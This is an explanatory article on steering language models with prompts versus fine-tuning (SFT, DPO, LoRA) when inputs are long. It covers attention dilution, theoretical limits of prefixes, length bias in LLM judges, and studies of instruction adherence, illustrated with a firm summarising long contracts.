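# Prompting and fine-tuning for steering language models on long inputs

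## Two ways to steer a language model

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text so far. It writes by picking one piece, adding it to the text and repeating. The output depends on the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers adjusted during training, and on the text the model starts from. Prompting changes the starting text and leaves the weights alone. Fine-tuning trains the weights further on examples of the desired behaviour, until the model behaves that way without being asked.

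For short tasks, the choice between prompting and fine-tuning is often a matter of convenience. Long inputs make the choice harder because the instructions are a small fraction of the text and each worked example takes up as much room as the input itself. Suppose a firm wants a 300-word summary of each contract it handles, and each contract is about 40,000 tokens long. The summaries should be in plain English and follow a house style that the firm's readers prefer, with deadlines first, sums of money in figures, and no legal Latin. The firm could describe that style in every prompt, or it could fine-tune a model on summaries its readers liked.

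### Tokens, windows and prompts

A token is the unit of text a model processes, usually a word or a fragment of one. The number of words per token depends on the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. For Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a model from September 2026, a million tokens hold about 555,000 words, compared with about 750,000 under the company's older tokenizers. The firm's contract is therefore 22,000 to 30,000 words long, or roughly 100 pages by Anthropic's rule of thumb that 200,000 tokens make about 500 pages. The summary is 400 to 540 tokens long, roughly a hundredth of the input.

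The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can handle at once, input and output together. For OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* it is 1,050,000 tokens, of which the input can fill 922,000, enough for 23 of the firm's contracts. Since the contract now fits, the obstacle is getting the right 300 words out of the model.

The prompt is all the text a model gets before it answers, including the request and the contract. Developers usually put standing instructions, such as the firm's rules on length and style, in a system prompt that comes before the user's text. A prompt can also contain demonstrations, which are example inputs paired with their outputs. Here a demonstration would be an old contract and its editor-approved summary, so each one adds another 40,000 tokens. Researchers use the term in-context learning when instructions or demonstrations change how a model behaves without changing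 its weights. The change lasts only while the text is in the prompt.

How well these methods work depends on the training the model has already had. A base model has learned only to predict the next token, and it tends to continue a request instead of carrying it out. In an example from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the base model GPT-3 was asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. It produced three more story assignments, none of them about a frog. An instruction-tuned model, which has had further training to follow instructions and answer as an assistant, wrote about the frog. Demonstrations can help a base model follow instructions, but *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) found that it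 usually still performs worse than its instruction-tuned version.

### Training on good outputs

The simplest way to train a behaviour in is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The firm collects contracts with good summaries and adjusts the weights so that those summaries become more probable. The training procedure lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the model currently predicts the examples:

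$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

$\theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ for the input, $y$ for the desired output, $y_t$ for its $t$-th token, and $y_{<t}$ for the output tokens before $y_t$. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.1, that token adds 2.3 to the loss; at 0.5 it adds 0.7. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) write the same objective in *LoRA* with the sign flipped, as a sum to maximize. The inner sum runs over output tokens only, so in the firm's case about 1% of the tokens in each training example count towards the loss. The other 99%, the contract, serve as context for predicting them.

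Preference enters training through the choice of $y$, because the formula itself has no term for it and would train the model on careless summaries in the same way. Editors might write the summaries themselves, readers might pick the best of several drafts, or the firm might discard every draft over 300 words. Preference-shaped data are training examples whose outputs people have written, chosen or filtered in ways like these.

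SFT leaves out the drafts readers rejected. Training only on the drafts they preferred pushes the model equally towards everything in them, including the deadline at the top, which readers cared about, and a stock phrase in the second sentence, which they didn't.

### Training on pairs

Preference tuning uses examples that each contain one input and two outputs, one preferred and one rejected. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has two stages. Developers first train a separate reward model to score the preferred output above the rejected one. They then adjust the language model by trial and error to produce high-scoring outputs, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

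Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to pursue the same goal without a separate reward model. Their method, DPO, rests on a standard assumption about choices, the Bradley–Terry model. Every output has a hidden score $r$, and the probability that people prefer one output to another depends only on the difference between the two scores. The next step is some algebra. For the language model $\pi$ that best trades score against drift from a starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the score must satisfy

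$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible output, which nobody can compute in practice. But it depends on the input alone. Both summaries in a pair belong to the same contract, so it drops out when one score is subtracted from the other. What remains is a loss that contains only probabilities the language model can supply:

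$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{g(y_w)}{g(y_l)}\right)\right], \qquad \text{where } g(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred output, $y_l$ is the rejected one, $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, normally taken after SFT. The ratio $g(y)$ measures how much more probable training has made an output $y$. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the method keeps the model near its starting point, $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over all the pairs.

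At the start, $g$ equals 1 for both outputs and the loss for a pair is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred summary and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.626 with $\beta$ at 0.1. Each update makes the preferred output more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the update is larger for pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model could degenerate.

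The DPO paper's main test compared training on good outputs alone with training on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. It started with a six-billion-parameter model that had already had SFT on human-written summaries of Reddit posts, and trained it further on people's preferences between summaries. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones about 61% of the time, and those from reinforcement learning did so 57% of the time. More SFT, on the preferred summaries alone, brought no significant gain over the starting model. This is decent evidence that the rejected outputs carry information. It is weaker evidence against SFT itself, because every model in the comparison had been through SFT and Reddit posts are much shorter than 100-page contracts.

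Either loss can be used with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method from Hu and colleagues that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. Most of a model's weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. For a frozen matrix $W_0$, the adapted model uses $W_0 + BA$, where $B$ is tall and thin and $A$ is short and wide. In GPT-3, a square matrix with 12,288 rows holds 151 million numbers, while an add-on of rank 4, meaning that $B$ has four columns and $A$ has four rows, holds about 98,000. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the unaltered model. Applying LoRA to two of the matrices in each layer of GPT-3 shrank the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A firm could keep one add-on for contracts and another for customer letters, and swap them on a single shared model.

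### An early comparison: InstructGPT

The best-known early contest between prompting and training is the 2022 study by Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI. They started from GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and tried it in four forms on requests of the kind that customers sent in:

- GPT-3 as it was.
- GPT-3 with a fixed few-shot prompt, that is, a handful of demonstrations, in front of each request. Two of the authors spent an hour each looking for good ones, and the team kept the prompt whose outputs scored best with its reward model.
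- An SFT model, with training data of about 13,000 prompts that included answers written by contractors.
- InstructGPT, which added reinforcement learning against a reward model. The data for the reward model came from 33,000 prompts, with contractors ranking between four and nine outputs for each.

The contractors ranked the models in that order, from worst to best. They chose InstructGPT's output over plain GPT-3's 85% of the time (±3 points) and over few-shot GPT-3's 71% of the time (±4 points). They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to plain GPT-3, which is over 100 times larger. Contractors who had supplied none of the training data gave similar rankings, so the models had learned more than the quirks of one group.

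The prompt clearly helped, and training clearly helped more, but it is unclear how far this applies to the firm's problem. The study compared two hours of prompt-writing with training that used human labour on tens of thousands of prompts. GPT-3 was also a base model, whereas people now normally write prompts for models that have already had both SFT and preference tuning. Everything in the study was short. The models had a window of about 2,000 tokens and the team dropped prompts of more than 1,000, so a single contract would have been twenty times too big for the window. Only about 4% of the requests were for summaries. InstructGPT also did worse on requests with several explicit constraints, and the paper lists writing a summary in a set number of sentences as a hard case.

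### Measuring what people prefer

The most common way to measure preference is pairwise choice. A person picks the better of two outputs for the same input, and a model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins. Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two anonymous models, converts these votes into chess-style ratings. People can instead score each output separately, on a scale of 1 to 7 in the InstructGPT study or 0 to 100 in later ones. Both methods take time and money, so researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares outputs in place of people.

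Human judgements are noisy. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries talked to four models without knowing which was which, then rated and ranked them. People ranked their highest-rated model first in only 69% of trials.

Length distorts all of these measures in the same direction. A longer answer has room for more content, and readers easily mistake the extra length for quality. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, every additional 100 characters in a model's first response multiplied the odds that people would choose it by 1.57. Every additional 100 characters over a whole conversation was associated with a rating 0.64 points higher out of 100, but this could be because people talk longer with models they like. GPT-4o showed a length bias of about the same size when simulating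 the same participants.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this more cleanly in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, because they changed the length of answers on purpose. AlpacaEval is a test in which a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. They added one sentence to the baseline model's own prompt and compared the new answers with its standard ones, against which its win rate is 50% by definition. Telling the model to be concise lowered its win rate to 22.9%, while telling it to give as much detail as possible raised it to 64.3%. An apparent gain from training can therefore come entirely from longer answers.

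To correct for this, they fit a regression that predicts the judge's choice from the identity of the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then set the length term to zero and recompute the win rate. The same two prompts then had win rates of 41.9% and 51.6%, and the correlation between the resulting ranking of models and Chatbot Arena's rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The correction is partial, since *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one small model's corrected win rate still moved between 23% and 29% as the requested length changed.

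Newer judges differ in whether they favour longer or shorter answers. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five of them on 50 pairs of answers in which one was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B and +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. Formatting was a bigger problem. Four of the five strongly favoured answers with headings and bullet points over plain prose with the same content.

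The order of the answers had little effect in Soumik's test, but order had a large effect when Kirk and colleagues asked GPT-4o, one of the same judges, to rank four whole conversations. GPT-4o ranked the first conversation top 34% of the time and the last 15% of the time, compared with the 25% expected for each without order bias. This is a reason for caution when using an LLM to judge long material.

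The firm specified a length for the contract summaries, and length can also bias votes between drafts. A 400-word draft may well beat a 300-word one in a vote even though it breaks the length rule. The firm therefore needs to measure the win rate between drafts of similar length separately from adherence, which is the share of summaries that meet its requirements (or the share of individual requirements met).

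## How a prompt influences the output and what it cannot change

Current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. When a model summarizes a 40,000-token contract, an instruction at the top of the prompt can therefore influence the summary only through attention, where it shares a fixed total weight with all the tokens of the contract.

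### One attention head, step by step

Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. Inside the model a token is a vector, meaning a list of numbers, and each head multiplies that vector by three tables of weights to get a query, a key and a value. The head then computes its output for a given token in four steps:

1. Compare the token's query with the key of every token up to that point, itself included. The better two vectors line up, the higher the score.
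2. Exponentiate each score, so that a lead of one point becomes a factor of 2.7.
3. Divide each result by the total, which gives weights that add up to 1.
4. Multiply each token's value by its weight and add the results.

Three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. Steps 2 and 3 together are called the softmax function.

Now suppose the text consists of an instruction of $m$ tokens followed by an input of $n$ tokens. The sum in step 4 splits into two parts:

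$$o = \alpha\,\bar v_{\text{instruction}} + (1-\alpha)\,\bar v_{\text{input}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\sum_{\text{instruction}} e^{s_j}}{\sum_{\text{instruction}} e^{s_j} + \sum_{\text{input}} e^{s_j}}$$

Here $s_j$ is the score of token $j$, and each $\bar v$ is the weighted average of the values in one group. The number $\alpha$ is the instruction's share of the exponentiated scores. The input group includes any part of the answer that the model has already written.

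If all scores are equal, $\alpha$ is just $m/(m+n)$. If every instruction token scores $g$ points higher than every input token, the instruction gets half the weight when $e^g = n/m$, so the lead it needs is $\ln(n/m)$. For an instruction of 200 tokens:

| Input length in tokens | Instruction's share at equal scores | Lead needed for half the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 9% | 2.3 |
| 40,000 (one contract) | 0.5% | 5.3 |
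| 100,000 | 0.2% | 6.2 |

The important tokens' share of the attention weight falls almost in proportion as the input grows, but the lead in score needed to make up for this grows slowly. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves in general that softmax needs a lead that grows with the logarithm of the length to keep a fixed share of the weight on a fixed number of important tokens. The same paper studies a replacement for softmax that can give low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero. With this replacement, the lead needed does not depend on length.

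This dilution also occurs in a trained model. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026), Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to identify the one document in its prompt that answers a question. As the collection grew to 10,000 documents, or about a million tokens, the right document's share of one layer's attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. Accuracy fell from 95.8% at about 45,000 tokens to 0.2% at a million. Individual heads still gave the right document the top score more often than the model identified it, so some of the signal was present in the scores but lost in the averaging.

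One remedy was to multiply all scores by the logarithm of the number of documents, $N$. A lead of $g$ then becomes $g \ln N$, and its exponential is $N^g$, which grows with the collection. Combined with a filter that let fewer documents into attention at intermediate layers, this raised accuracy at a million tokens to about 20%, roughly what a conventional search model built on the same base achieved. The model had trained on only 256 documents at a time, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of dilution from that of unfamiliar lengths.

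### What the calculation leaves out

The shares in the table illustrate why long inputs are difficult, but they don't predict how often a model will break an instruction. Researchers have to measure that directly. One reason is that the shares assume equal scores, while training makes the scores in a head far from equal. Gollapudi and colleagues measured a share of 0.91 for one document among many, much more than equal scores would give it.

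Instructions also influence the summary indirectly, through the contract's tokens. These tokens attend to an instruction placed before them, so from the second layer on, their vectors carry some information about it. The effect is strongest early in the contract. If all attention scores are equal, the contract's 200th token gives half its attention weight to a 200-token instruction, and later tokens give it less. When the model writes the summary, attending to the contract therefore also brings in some of the instruction's influence. An instruction placed after the contract can't act this way, because the contract's tokens can't attend to text that follows them.

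Every token the model writes also becomes context for the next one. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) studied activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal state as it runs. They proved that, for a single head with everything else held fixed and under a mild condition on its weights, shifting the vector of one existing token can have exactly the same effect as adding a prompt token. The proof does not cover whole models. In experiments on four models and five tasks, they steered only a short stretch starting at the last token of the prompt, sometimes just that one token. This often kept much of the effect of steering throughout the whole answer. A strong early influence can evidently persist through the text it helped to produce, even if it later receives only a small share of direct attention.

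### A prefix cannot reorder attention

So far the question has been how much weight an instruction gets. What happens to the remaining weight is a separate matter, and here there is an exact result. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, analysed prefixes, meaning any steering text or steering vectors placed before the input. Within a layer, a prefix leaves the scores between input tokens as they were and only adds terms to the total in step 3. Every weight on the input therefore shrinks by the same factor:

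$$A'_{ij} = (1-\alpha_i)\,A_{ij}$$

The weight that token $i$ gives to input token $j$ is $A_{ij}$ without the prefix and $A'_{ij}$ with it, and $\alpha_i$ is the share of token $i$'s weight that goes to the prefix. Suppose a head gives 30% of its weight to the payment clause and 10% to the termination date. A prefix that takes half of the weight leaves them with 15% and 5%. The payment clause still gets three times as much weight as the termination date, and no choice of prefix can change that ratio in this layer.

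If the prefix is a single vector, the layer's new output is $\alpha_i$ times a constant plus $(1-\alpha_i)$ times the old output. The prefix pushes the output towards one fixed point, and the input affects only how far it moves. This is what Petrov and colleagues mean when they say that a prefix can only bias an attention layer. A longer prefix can push the output in more directions, at most one per vector, but in the prefixes they examined, the split of attention among those vectors hardly varied between inputs.

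Fine-tuning has no such restriction. Apart from a scaling factor, the score between tokens $i$ and $j$ is $x_i^\top H x_j$, where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are their vectors and $H$ combines the head's query and key weights. Training can replace $H$ with $H + \Delta H$, which raises the scores of some pairs and lowers those of others. The termination date could then receive more weight than the payment clause.

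For ordinary text, the theorem holds strictly only in the first attention layer. In later layers, the prefix has already altered the input tokens' vectors, so attention among them can shift. Petrov and colleagues analyzed this for two attention layers with nothing in between. The prefix adds terms to the second layer's scores that involve the content of one token at a time, but the term that compares the two tokens still uses the original $H$. Fine-tuning can change that term too. They leave open whether text placed after the input can do more than text placed before it, since the vectors of text placed after depend on the input in deeper layers.

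Petrov and colleagues tested this limit by training very small transformers on number puzzles. One model, with a single layer and a single attention head, learned to sort ten digits into ascending order and got 91% of sequences right. Full fine-tuning then taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but a trained prefix scored 0%. The prefix failed because it could not reverse the model's learned pattern of attending to the smallest digits first.

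A second model was trained on four tasks in equal proportion: sorting digits in ascending order, sorting them in descending order, adding one to each digit and adding two to each digit. The input did not indicate which task was meant, so the model got each right about a quarter of the time. A prefix of one vector could select any of the four tasks with 90% to 98% accuracy. In a deeper model trained on the same tasks, a prefix of 12 vectors produced a new combination, sorting and then adding one, with 93% accuracy. But it reached only 1% on a task that needed a new skill, replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs. A LoRA add-on with the same number of trainable parameters as a 12-vector prefix learned this counting task to 92% accuracy in a four-layer model, where the prefix scored 0%, so the size of the prefix was not the obstacle.

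These experiments suggest a distinction between eliciting or combining skills the model already has and teaching it a new one. The firm's house style seems to require only existing skills. An instruction-tuned model can already summarise, write plain English and put a date in the first line, so the prompt only has to elicit these behaviours together. It is harder to say what would count as a new skill for a large model, because its training covers so much that many apparently new tasks may be combinations of old ones. Petrov and colleagues leave open how far their results apply beyond toy models.

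Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) draw a similar distinction using probability theory in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*. They treat a model trained on many tasks as a Bayesian predictor that starts with a probability for each task and updates it on the evidence in the prompt. The puzzle model with four tasks fits this description well. It starts at 25% for each task, and the prefix acts as evidence for one of them. The model that had only ever sorted in ascending order started with a probability of zero for descending order, which no evidence can raise. On this account, some target tasks require changing the model's weights.

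Researchers disagree about which limit matters more in large models. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, found that learned prefixes change attention patterns considerably in deep models but still perform badly. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 reached 21% accuracy with a prefix of 32 vectors, compared with 67% with LoRA. They attribute the poor performance to $\alpha$, because a prefix that is short relative to the input has too little effect, and a long one takes too much weight from the input. Their alternative moves the learned part outside softmax, where it no longer competes for weight, and reached 71%. This is some evidence for their explanation, but the alternative also replaced the prefix with a more flexible set of trainable numbers, which could account for some of the gain, and they did not vary the length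 of the input to test the explanation.

### Theorems about ordinary text prompts

*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) presents limits that apply to whole transformers of any depth. A hard prompt is a prefix of ordinary tokens, while a soft prompt consists of learned vectors that need not correspond to any words.

Yu and colleagues define a task as a finite set of queries, each with one correct answer, and use the same prefix for all of them. They measure success by the loss $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model produces exactly the correct answer. Models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, and "with high probability" in their paper refers to this sampling, since the task, the prefix and the weights are all fixed.

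"Short" and "long" describe the length of the prefix relative to the answers, regardless of the document's length. If the answers have length $L$, a short prefix grows more slowly than $L$, for example like $\sqrt{L}$, and a long one grows faster, for example like $L^2$. Since these are growth rates, they don't classify any single case. For example, a 200-token instruction for a 400-token summary could count as short, because its length equals $10\sqrt{L}$, or as proportional, because its length also equals $L/2$.

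**Finding the best prefix is NP-hard.** No algorithm can find it efficiently in every case unless P = NP, even with one query and one answer. The proof constructs a transformer for which a successful prefix encodes the solution to a logic puzzle from a class known to be hard. This is a worst-case result about the best possible prefix, and it does not rule out searching for a good one. Fine-tuning does not guarantee finding the best weights either, but it has a practical advantage. Weights vary continuously, so training can follow the slope of the loss, whereas a search over words has to jump between them.

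**No fixed model has a prefix for every task.** Yu and colleagues construct a set of queries to show this. For each transformer, there is some set of answers to these queries that it cannot produce with any prefix whose length is at most polynomial in the length of the answers. As the prefix grows, the model's outputs for two of the queries become more alike, but the task requires them to differ. The result depends on allowing answers of any length. If their length is capped, some transformer designed around the queries has a prefix for every set of answers. Changing the weights avoids the problem. For any finite task of this kind, some transformer reproduces all the answers, though each task may need a different one, possibly of a different size.

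**Short prefixes rarely fix a model's performance on a long task.** For long enough answers, a short prefix hardly changes the average loss per token. The prefix may strongly affect the first sentences, but its influence is again diluted, this time by the model's own output, which takes up more and more of the context. There are also far fewer short prefixes than long answers, so most long answers have no short prefix that singles them out. A weight update does not fade in this way because it applies in full to every token.

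The theorem limits how well a short prefix can make a model produce "exactly the correct answer", meaning one specific long text. Satisfying a preference, such as one about style, is a much weaker demand. A model with an average loss of 0.5 per token gives a particular 1,000-token answer a probability of $e^{-500}$, but it can still write well, because readers accept many different summaries of the same contract. An instruction that moves the deadline into the first sentence may matter a great deal to them and barely affect the average loss.

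**Very long prefixes can make the answer nearly independent of the query.** Yu and colleagues consider two queries of the same length that end in the same token, and an answer longer than either. They prove that for any transformer, if the prefix is long enough relative to the answer, the two queries get that answer with almost the same probability. For example, if the loss is 0.1 for the first query and can differ by at most 0.05 for the second, the model gives the answer 90% of the time for the first and at least 86% for the second. With $N$ such queries that all need different answers, the average loss cannot fall much below $\ln N$, which is the loss from guessing among the answers at random.

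The head calculation shows where this comes from. A query of fixed length $m$ needs a lead of $\ln(n/m)$ to match the attention given to a prefix of length $n$. The required lead grows without limit as the prefix gets longer, but a transformer with fixed weights can only produce leads up to some maximum. The prefix length at which that maximum becomes too small depends on the model, and the theorem does not specify it. The theorem does not cover the firm's case if the contract counts as the query, because the contract is longer than the summary. It could apply if the contract counts as the prefix and the query is a short question about it. But models routinely give different answers to different questions about one long document, so for them the threshold must lie beyond such lengths. Fine-tuning helps by making the long prefix unnecessary, but the theorem still applies to a fine-tuned model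 that gets a very long prefix.

Prefixes that grow in proportion to the answer escape both of the last two limits in some transformers, though not in all. From this Yu and colleagues derive the advice to keep the prompt's length proportional to the answer's. They tried it on 90 problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and counted how many each model solved at the first attempt:

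| Prefix | Qwen-7B | Qwen-14B | LLaMA-70B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| One sentence asking for a strict step-by-step proof | 12 | 19 | 30 | 59 |
| A hint for the problem at hand | 42 | 72 | 75 | 84 |
| The hints for all 90 problems | 30 | 61 | 59 | 77 |

These numbers only weakly support a rule about length. Yu and colleagues made each hint by condensing the solution to about a tenth of its length, so the prefixes in the second and third rows differ in what they reveal as well as in length. The fourth row is more informative. Models given all 90 hints sometimes followed the hint for the wrong problem, as the theory would suggest, but they still solved 18 to 42 more problems than with no prefix. The query was clearly still determining most of the answers.

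### Prompts that can produce any function

Another group of theorems seems to imply the opposite, that prompts are universal. This means that for any function in some broad class, there is a prefix that makes a fixed transformer approximate that function as closely as one likes.

Petrov and colleagues gave an example in the same 2023 paper. If a vocabulary has $V$ tokens, there are $V^V$ ways to assign a one-token answer to every one-token query. A text prefix of one token can select at most $V$ of them. In a transformer built for the purpose, a single soft-prompt vector can select any of them, because the vector contains the whole table of answers and the network looks up the right entry. This is consistent with the bias theorem because attention among the input tokens doesn't have to change. A follow-up by the same group extended the idea to functions from sequences to sequences. According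 to the survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), one attention head is enough for this if the number of layers grows in proportion to the sequence length. In *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025), Nakada, Ji and colleagues designed a transformer that a prompt can program to imitate other neural networks. One version has eight layers and needs fewer prompt tokens because of a specially chosen activation function in the first layer.

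All of these proofs rely on specially chosen transformer weights, and nobody has shown that ordinary training produces such weights. Hsu and Lai (2026) removed the need to choose the weights in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*. They proved that, for a network with one attention layer with random, untrained weights, a suitable soft prompt almost surely exists for any function that meets a mild smoothness condition.

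The construction uses the same four steps as before. It takes $n$ sample points where the function's output is known and makes one prefix vector for each. Solving linear equations gives each vector a key that scores higher the closer the query is to the sample point, and a value equal to the known output there. The attention output is then an average of the known outputs in which the nearest points count most, a standard statistical method called kernel regression. The query token also gives unwanted weight to itself, which Hsu and Lai suppress by raising the scores of all the prefix vectors together, pushing $\alpha$ towards 1.

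This prompt works by taking nearly all of the attention and storing the answers itself. The input is a single vector instead of a document, and the prefix vectors need not correspond to any words. For a function with a bounded slope on a ten-dimensional set of inputs, the guaranteed error falls roughly as $n^{-1/6}$, where $n$ is the number of prefix vectors, so reducing the error tenfold takes about a million times as many vectors.

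## Why instructions in a prompt are followed unreliably on long inputs

When the firm puts a 40,000-token contract into its prompt, the input gets longer and the house rules end up further from the summary they apply to. House rules also tend to accumulate over time, and someone has to choose their wording, format and place in the prompt. The length of the input, the distance between the rules and the summary, the number of rules and their presentation can each lower adherence. Researchers have tried to vary one of these factors while holding the others constant, which is useful because the remedies differ.

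### Length

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model does worse on a longer input even when it can easily find the information it needs. They took short problems that models usually solve: school mathematics, multiple-choice questions, small programming tasks, and sums of three numbers from a list of 50. They split each problem into the information and the question, and put up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays in between. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the problem and counted any deviation from the original as a failure.

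Llama 3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly at 30,000 tokens, about as many as without the essays. Its accuracy at answering them still fell by 24.2%. Du and colleagues then varied the filler to find out why:

- **Blank spaces instead of essays**, to remove distraction. Llama's accuracy on the sums still fell by 48%.
- **Blank spaces in front of the whole problem**, so that the information and the question stayed together. Llama lost up to 20% and Mistral 7B, another small model, up to 17%.
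- **Masked filler**, which the model could not attend to at all. Llama's accuracy on the sums fell from 97% to 47%, and Mistral's from 66% to 32%.

Masked tokens get no attention weight, so in that run the useful tokens kept the same total share of attention as in a short prompt, and dilution can't explain the drop. The information and the question were still further apart than in a short prompt, and Du and colleagues attribute the drop to a bias in the positions that models learn from in training. However, the phrase "length alone" in their title goes a little further than their evidence. Keeping the problem together removed the gap but left blanks that could draw attention, while masking stopped the blanks from drawing attention but left the gap. No run removed both, so the effect of length may be dilution and distance combined.

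The reported drops range from 13.9% to 85% across five models, but the large commercial models mostly had much smaller drops than the two small open ones. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost nothing on the sums, 1 point on multiple choice and 7 points on school mathematics. Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on school mathematics. A Claude Sonnet model lost 68 points on multiple choice, but two of its four rows of results are identical, which looks like a copying error. Only the two open models took the recitation test, because the commercial ones sometimes refused to recite, so perfect retrieval is an assumption for the three commercial models.

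Du and colleagues propose shortening the input. The model recites the relevant passage, then answers in a fresh prompt that contains only that passage and the question. On school mathematics problems padded with 26,250 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to the 70.6% it reached with no filler. GPT-4o gained at most 4 points on questions about long collections of documents, where its accuracy had fallen less. The firm could do something similar by having the model copy out the clauses on dates, sums and parties, then write the summary from those clauses and the house rules. This works only if the model copies the right clauses, because the second prompt leaves out the rest of the contract.

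Newer models can look up single facts in much longer inputs. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on slices of a generated reference book. The book described 8,780 fictional star systems, guilds and creatures, so no model could know the answers from training. The models recalled 98% to 100% of the facts in inputs of up to 64,000 tokens. Beyond that, results depended on the model and on the layout of the text. At 512,000 tokens, Gemini 3.5 Flash still recalled 93% to 100%, while Claude Sonnet 5 recalled 67% to 87%.

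Near the limit, the models typically failed by refusing to answer. None of them invented an answer in 5,760 questions about facts that the book didn't contain. When Eliav asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to confirm a false statement, it never declined to answer at 2,000 tokens, but it declined 70% of the time at 64,000, where its recall was still nearly perfect, and 90% of the time at 128,000.

By this measure, the firm's contract is well within range. But Eliav's questions name the entity they are about, so the model can search for a matching name. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes an earlier test, NoLiMa, that removed this overlap in wording. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of the 13 models tested fell below half of their own short-input accuracy. Finding a fact is also easier than following a rule throughout a summary.

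### Distance between the rule and the answer

Long conversations are useful for studying the effect of distance from an instruction, because a user can state a rule once and expect it to hold for hours. For *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) collected 1,446 rules on style, language, format and numbers that real users had given to chatbots, such as to be snarky in every answer or to avoid pronouns. They discarded rules that models obey anyway and rules on which LLM judges disagreed. They then simulated users who each ask 50 consecutive everyday questions, and had an LLM judge check every answer from 11 models against the rules in force.

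| When the user states the rules | Average drop in accuracy, turn 1 to turn 50 | Drop for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One rule at the start | 26% | 12% at most |
| Three rules at the start | 38% | 25% |
| One rule at the start, two more later | 63% | 40% |
| Rules added or replaced at random | 27% | 9% |

In another version, the user replaced the rule with a new one every ten turns. Each time, accuracy rose back to about its first-turn level, even at turn 41, when the conversation was nearly at its longest. Length alone therefore can't explain why the model followed older rules poorly, and the age of the rule is a better explanation. However, accuracy often fell faster after each replacement than it had after the first turn. One possible reason is that the model's earlier answers, written under other rules, serve as examples of ignoring the current one, but nobody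 has tested this.

Having more rules at the end than at the beginning accounts for only part of the 63% drop, because once the third rule had arrived, models did worse than those that had received three rules at the start. Canaverde and colleagues also let the oldest turns drop out when a conversation outgrew a model's context window, so in the first three rows the rule could disappear. That can't have happened in the fourth row, where every active rule was at most 15 turns old. The judge was somewhat too strict. On answers with known verdicts, it rejected 11.5% of those that obeyed the rule and accepted only 0.7% of those that broke it, so true adherence was probably higher than the scores throughout.

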